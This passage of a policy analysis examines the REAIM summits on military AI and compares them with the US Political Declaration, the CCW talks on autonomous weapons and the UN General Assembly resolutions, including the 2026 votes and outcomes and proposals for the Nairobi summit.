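The optimistic view is that REAIM does not depend on the great powers. Harjani and Liu pointed out that two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, had started it and could sustain it. Horowitz and Kahn went further and advised middle powers to keep inviting the United States and China but not to worry about how much they take part. They thought the summits could then concentrate on training, shared practice and "rules of the road" for everyone else, and that it would be a mistake to scale REAIM back and wait for US policy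 to settle.

The Pathways does have endorsers whose conduct matters. Ukraine uses AI-enabled drones in a major war, the United Kingdom and France are nuclear powers, and South Korea and Turkey export weapons widely. But Horowitz and Kahn's advice is hard to reconcile with their explanation for the low number of signatures. If smaller states hesitate to sign what the great powers might oppose, middle powers do have to worry about what Washington and Beijing think.

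How far middle powers can succeed probably depends on the kind of norm. Testing a targeting program and training its operators help an army avoid hitting its own troops or the wrong building, whatever its enemies do, so middle powers can maintain these practices without anyone else's agreement. A rule that slows an army down, such as requiring a person to examine every target, may put it at a disadvantage if its opponent has no such rule. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the absence of the leading powers matters much more here. It matters most for the risk that AI could escalate a crisis between the United States and China, because other countries' promises can't bind either of them.

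Brekelmans had answered a milder version of the criticism in Seoul, after about 30 governments, including China's, declined to endorse the Blueprint. He called for realism, saying "we will never have the whole world on board" (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). This is a fair defence of going ahead without unanimity, but it was easier to make when the United States was still among the endorsers.

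He also asked how to deal with countries that do not comply, and wrote on X that principles and agreements were necessary "to confront countries that break rules", DW reported. REAIM is poorly placed to confront either of the two leading powers over broken rules, since neither has endorsed its most detailed text. Either could still endorse it later, and a future US administration could do so without Senate ratification.

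## How do the summits relate to the UN talks and to the US Political Declaration?

REAIM is one of four main diplomatic tracks on military AI. The United States started another with its Political Declaration. The other two are at the UN. One is the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The other is a series of General Assembly resolutions on military AI in general.

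| | REAIM | Political Declaration | CCW talks | General Assembly resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All military AI | All military AI and autonomy | Autonomous weapons only | All military AI |
| Who takes part | States other than Russia, companies, academics, campaigners | States that endorse it | 128 parties decide; other states and groups may attend | All 193 UN members |
| Decision rule | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Consensus, so any party can block | Majority vote |
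| Legal force | None | None | Open; a protocol would bind states that ratify it | Recommendations only |
| Position in late 2026 | Fourth summit due in April 2027 | On hold since 2025 | States have until 2028 to develop an instrument | First Committee approved a third resolution in October |

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor the General Assembly resolutions as well as REAIM, and the Netherlands also chaired the CCW's expert talks in 2026.

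### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration at the summit in The Hague, then revised the text and opened it for endorsement in November 2023. The revised version has ten measures. Under these, armed forces should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train the people who use or approve a system. They should also give each system explicit, well-defined uses, test it for those uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, but China and Russia had not.

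Much of this resembles the Pathways to Action, so REAIM took three years to reach the level of detail the United States had already offered in 2023. The Declaration's first draft also asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this provision from the November version, but the Blueprint for Action included it ten months later in almost the same words.

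The Declaration depended heavily on the US government. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, writes that the Biden administration held only one plenary meeting. The endorsers formed three working groups there, on assurance (establishing that a system works as intended), accountability and oversight. He dates the meeting to November 2024, but a news report he links to in the same passage is from March 2024, so March is almost certainly right. The groups therefore had about ten months before President Trump took office and his administration paused the effort. REAIM lost American support a year later but carried on because other governments were hosting it.

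### The CCW talks and the November 2026 outcome

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that many major military states want to keep the autonomous weapons talks in the CCW for this reason. The rule also appeals to supporters of a treaty, since any agreement would have the consent of the countries whose weapons matter most. Dutch ministers gave this reason in 2023 when they declined to seek a ban elsewhere.

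On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that all 128 parties had agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 made a similar complaint in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reporting that language on human control and protection had been dropped.

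The treaty's Review Conference then opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

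At the UN talks, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. It also quotes Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns for new international law, who called the result "pushing the can down the road".

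Fihn's description seems closer to the truth. The states that opposed binding rules in November will still have a veto in 2028, and nothing in the compromise gives them a reason to change their minds. The supporters do have an agreed text to build on and a fairly short deadline, and a diplomat who attended, quoted in Geo News, said a protocol "remains a possibility".

### The General Assembly resolutions

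The General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, so no single country can block one. Draft resolutions on arms go first to its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly.

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed their first UN resolution on military AI, resolution 79/239, in 2024. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against. The resolution led to a June 2025 report in which the UN secretary-general collected the views of states and others. The follow-up, resolution 80/58, set up a three-day discussion of the report in Geneva. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at under $80,000.

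The United States voted against the resolution anyway, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Klare gives the First Committee's vote on 6 November 2025 as 166 to 5, but the chair announces 163 to 5 in an automatic transcript of the meeting (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

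The US delegate said Washington would reject all efforts by the UN "to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with power over American forces, and that letting the UN determine AI's future would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty". A three-day discussion could not control any country's army, so the objection was to where the process might lead. The sponsors had not ruled out such a result. The Dutch delegate promised a gradual approach and told the committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint".

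The United States did not take part in the Geneva exchanges of 15–17 June 2026. Participants discussed systems that recommend courses of action to commanders and targeting programs such as Maven, which American forces had used earlier that year to help identify targets in Iran. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the proposed responses ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on these proposals, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but most agreed that talks should continue.

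Many states wanted a more permanent forum. Just Security reports that most favoured a new UN process open to everyone, and that many had in mind an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. China supported a new process, and Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the big powers.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour. Adoption requires a separate vote of the full General Assembly. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website, says the text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The term suggests something firmer than the informal exchanges but less than the working group that many states wanted. The sponsors may have been cautious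 because the committee voted 17 days before the CCW conference opened, when nobody knew whether the autonomous weapons talks would continue.

### Complaints that the UN texts are too weak

Campaigners complain that the UN talks go on for years without producing limits on weapons. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said after the November conference that states had settled for talking about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year" (ABC News). This is a fair criticism of the CCW, but it should be aimed mainly at the governments that use the veto.

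Some governments had similar complaints about resolution 80/58, even though they voted for it. Mexico objected that the sponsors had resisted clear language on human control. Egypt, one of the countries that helped prepare the text, wanted firmer wording on control and thought the resolution should not treat AI's opportunities as equal to its risks (UN Transcripts).

The resolution needed only a majority, so a veto does not explain this weakness. The sponsors seem to have preferred wide support to stronger wording. The vote on AI in nuclear command systems gives some idea of how much support a tougher text might have lost. The First Committee approved that resolution on the same day by only 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare). Wide support makes sense for a resolution that only arranges talks, but the case for it will be weaker if the talks start to produce standards.

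The sponsors kept the resolution's reference to human rights law, which protects people in war as well as in peace. Russia, the United States and India objected to applying it to military AI. India voted for the resolution as a whole but said that humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs war. The committee voted 144 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to keep the paragraph on human rights law.

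### Does REAIM fragment diplomacy?

Just Security warns that overlapping processes may cause confusion, scatter effort and make states lose momentum. Diplomats already struggle to keep up with UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. The burden is heaviest for small foreign ministries, where one person may cover all of them.

The number of forums is still growing. In June 2026 UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security, and in October it announced a forum there for people from "every relevant sector". ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) calls it the first international forum of its kind, although REAIM had brought together much the same people since 2023. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

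Having several forums also lets a government refuse to act in one while professing support for another. The United States told the First Committee that it welcomed engagement "outside the UN", and three months later declined to endorse the Pathways, which had been negotiated outside the UN. Russia proposed moving the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus. Just Security calls this perhaps mischievous, because American objections had already kept the Commission from meeting formally in 2026. REAIM adds another forum, but governments could use this tactic without it.

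The evidence is weak for the more serious charge, that REAIM draws effort away from a treaty on autonomous weapons. The CCW talks had made little progress for years before the first summit. Russia, the main obstacle in November, has never taken part in REAIM, so it can hardly be using REAIM's texts as a substitute for a treaty. The charge was more plausible in 2023 and 2024, when the United States was promoting its own voluntary declaration.

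The Dutch chairmanship of the treaty talks shows that REAIM's founders have not abandoned them. But neither the Netherlands nor South Korea was among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. The Netherlands had good reason to stay neutral as chair, but South Korea did not have that reason. Austria endorsed the Pathways and also pushed for a treaty, which shows that a government can do both.

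Just Security expects the sponsors to answer that the summits bring in people from outside government and would complement a universal UN process. HCSS, which published the Global Commission's report, similarly argues that the forums can "reinforce rather than duplicate each other", and cites the General Assembly resolution as a good example. HCSS has an interest in REAIM's success, but its example is strong because the two governments that started REAIM took military AI to the UN within two years, and far more countries supported the resolution there than had endorsed any summit text.

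Their success there makes REAIM less distinctive. Resolution 80/58 opened the Geneva exchanges to academics, campaigners and industry, so the presence of companies no longer sets the summits apart. But Russia objected to this openness, and Just Security suggests that a consensus rule could make both Russia and the United States more willing to join a future UN process. If that process needs Russian consent, companies and campaigners may be excluded again, which would give REAIM a clearer purpose.

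### The charge that a narrow group imposes its solutions

At the June exchanges, Russia called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of using it to impose ready-made solutions on others. Russia had told the First Committee in 2025 that the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" based on the concept of responsible use.

The word "impose" is wrong, because REAIM's texts are not binding. "Narrow" is at best partly right. The organisers excluded Russia, and the latest text has only 45 endorsers, but these include Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal. The First Committee also voted separately on a paragraph that Russia had criticised for promoting the summits and other non-inclusive meetings. According to the UN Transcripts record, 146 states voted to keep it, ten abstained and none voted against. The vote suggests that few governments share Russia's hostility to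 REAIM, though it doesn't prove that they are enthusiastic about it.

Part of Russia's complaint deserves more attention because Mexico, which supported the resolution, made it too. Mexico objected to the repeated phrase "responsible use" because UN members had never agreed what it meant, and it suspected the sponsors of deciding the meaning in advance. It also disliked treating talks among small like-minded groups as inclusive. REAIM has used the word "responsible" since 2023, and its founders brought it to the UN. Governments that were absent when the summits developed the idea can reasonably ask to discuss it from the beginning.

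Russia is a poor advocate for inclusion because it used its veto in November against the wishes of around 100 countries. Kenya could test Russia's sincerity by inviting it to Nairobi, but Ukraine and some European governments might then stay away.

### What Nairobi could add

Kenya announced on 19 June 2026, two days after the Geneva exchanges ended, that it would host the next summit. Harjani thinks the summit's most important task is to clarify what REAIM offers that the UN does not. He argues that the UN report and exchanges had not yet produced specific points of agreement among states, so REAIM could build agreement on technical questions that do not suit the General Assembly, such as AI's effect on military decisions, the enforcement of international law, and ways of testing systems.

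He would stop treating an outcome document as the summit's main product. The summit could instead create working groups to write guidelines on particular issues, an idea he takes from the Political Declaration. This looks like his most useful proposal. The Pathways already calls for armies to test their systems, and a group of engineers and officers could work out what a good test of a targeting program involves. The proposal would also preserve part of the American project, whose working groups didn't have enough time for anyone to judge whether the model works.

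Harjani also proposes a permanent platform for talking to companies. UNIDIR is already preparing voluntary guidelines for industry (ABC News), so a separate REAIM platform would add to the duplication that critics complain about unless it worked with UNIDIR. Finally, he suggests expanding the regional consultations so that more countries can train officials and build expertise. Kenya has experience with these consultations because it convened the African meetings in 2024 and 2025. According to Just Security, Nairobi could also give governments in the global south better access to the companies and others that develop the technology.

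Dropping the outcome document would remove the list of endorsers, one of the few measures of support that outsiders can check. The organisers may be tempted to drop it because endorsements fell in A Coruña, which would be the wrong reason. Working groups with published members, deadlines and results would be a good replacement.

Nairobi may also offer a rare chance to involve American officials. According to Just Security, the current administration will almost certainly not engage directly with any UN process on military AI, but it has not rejected REAIM in the same way. Its objection to UN work also has limits. Geiss said UNIDIR's new centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China.
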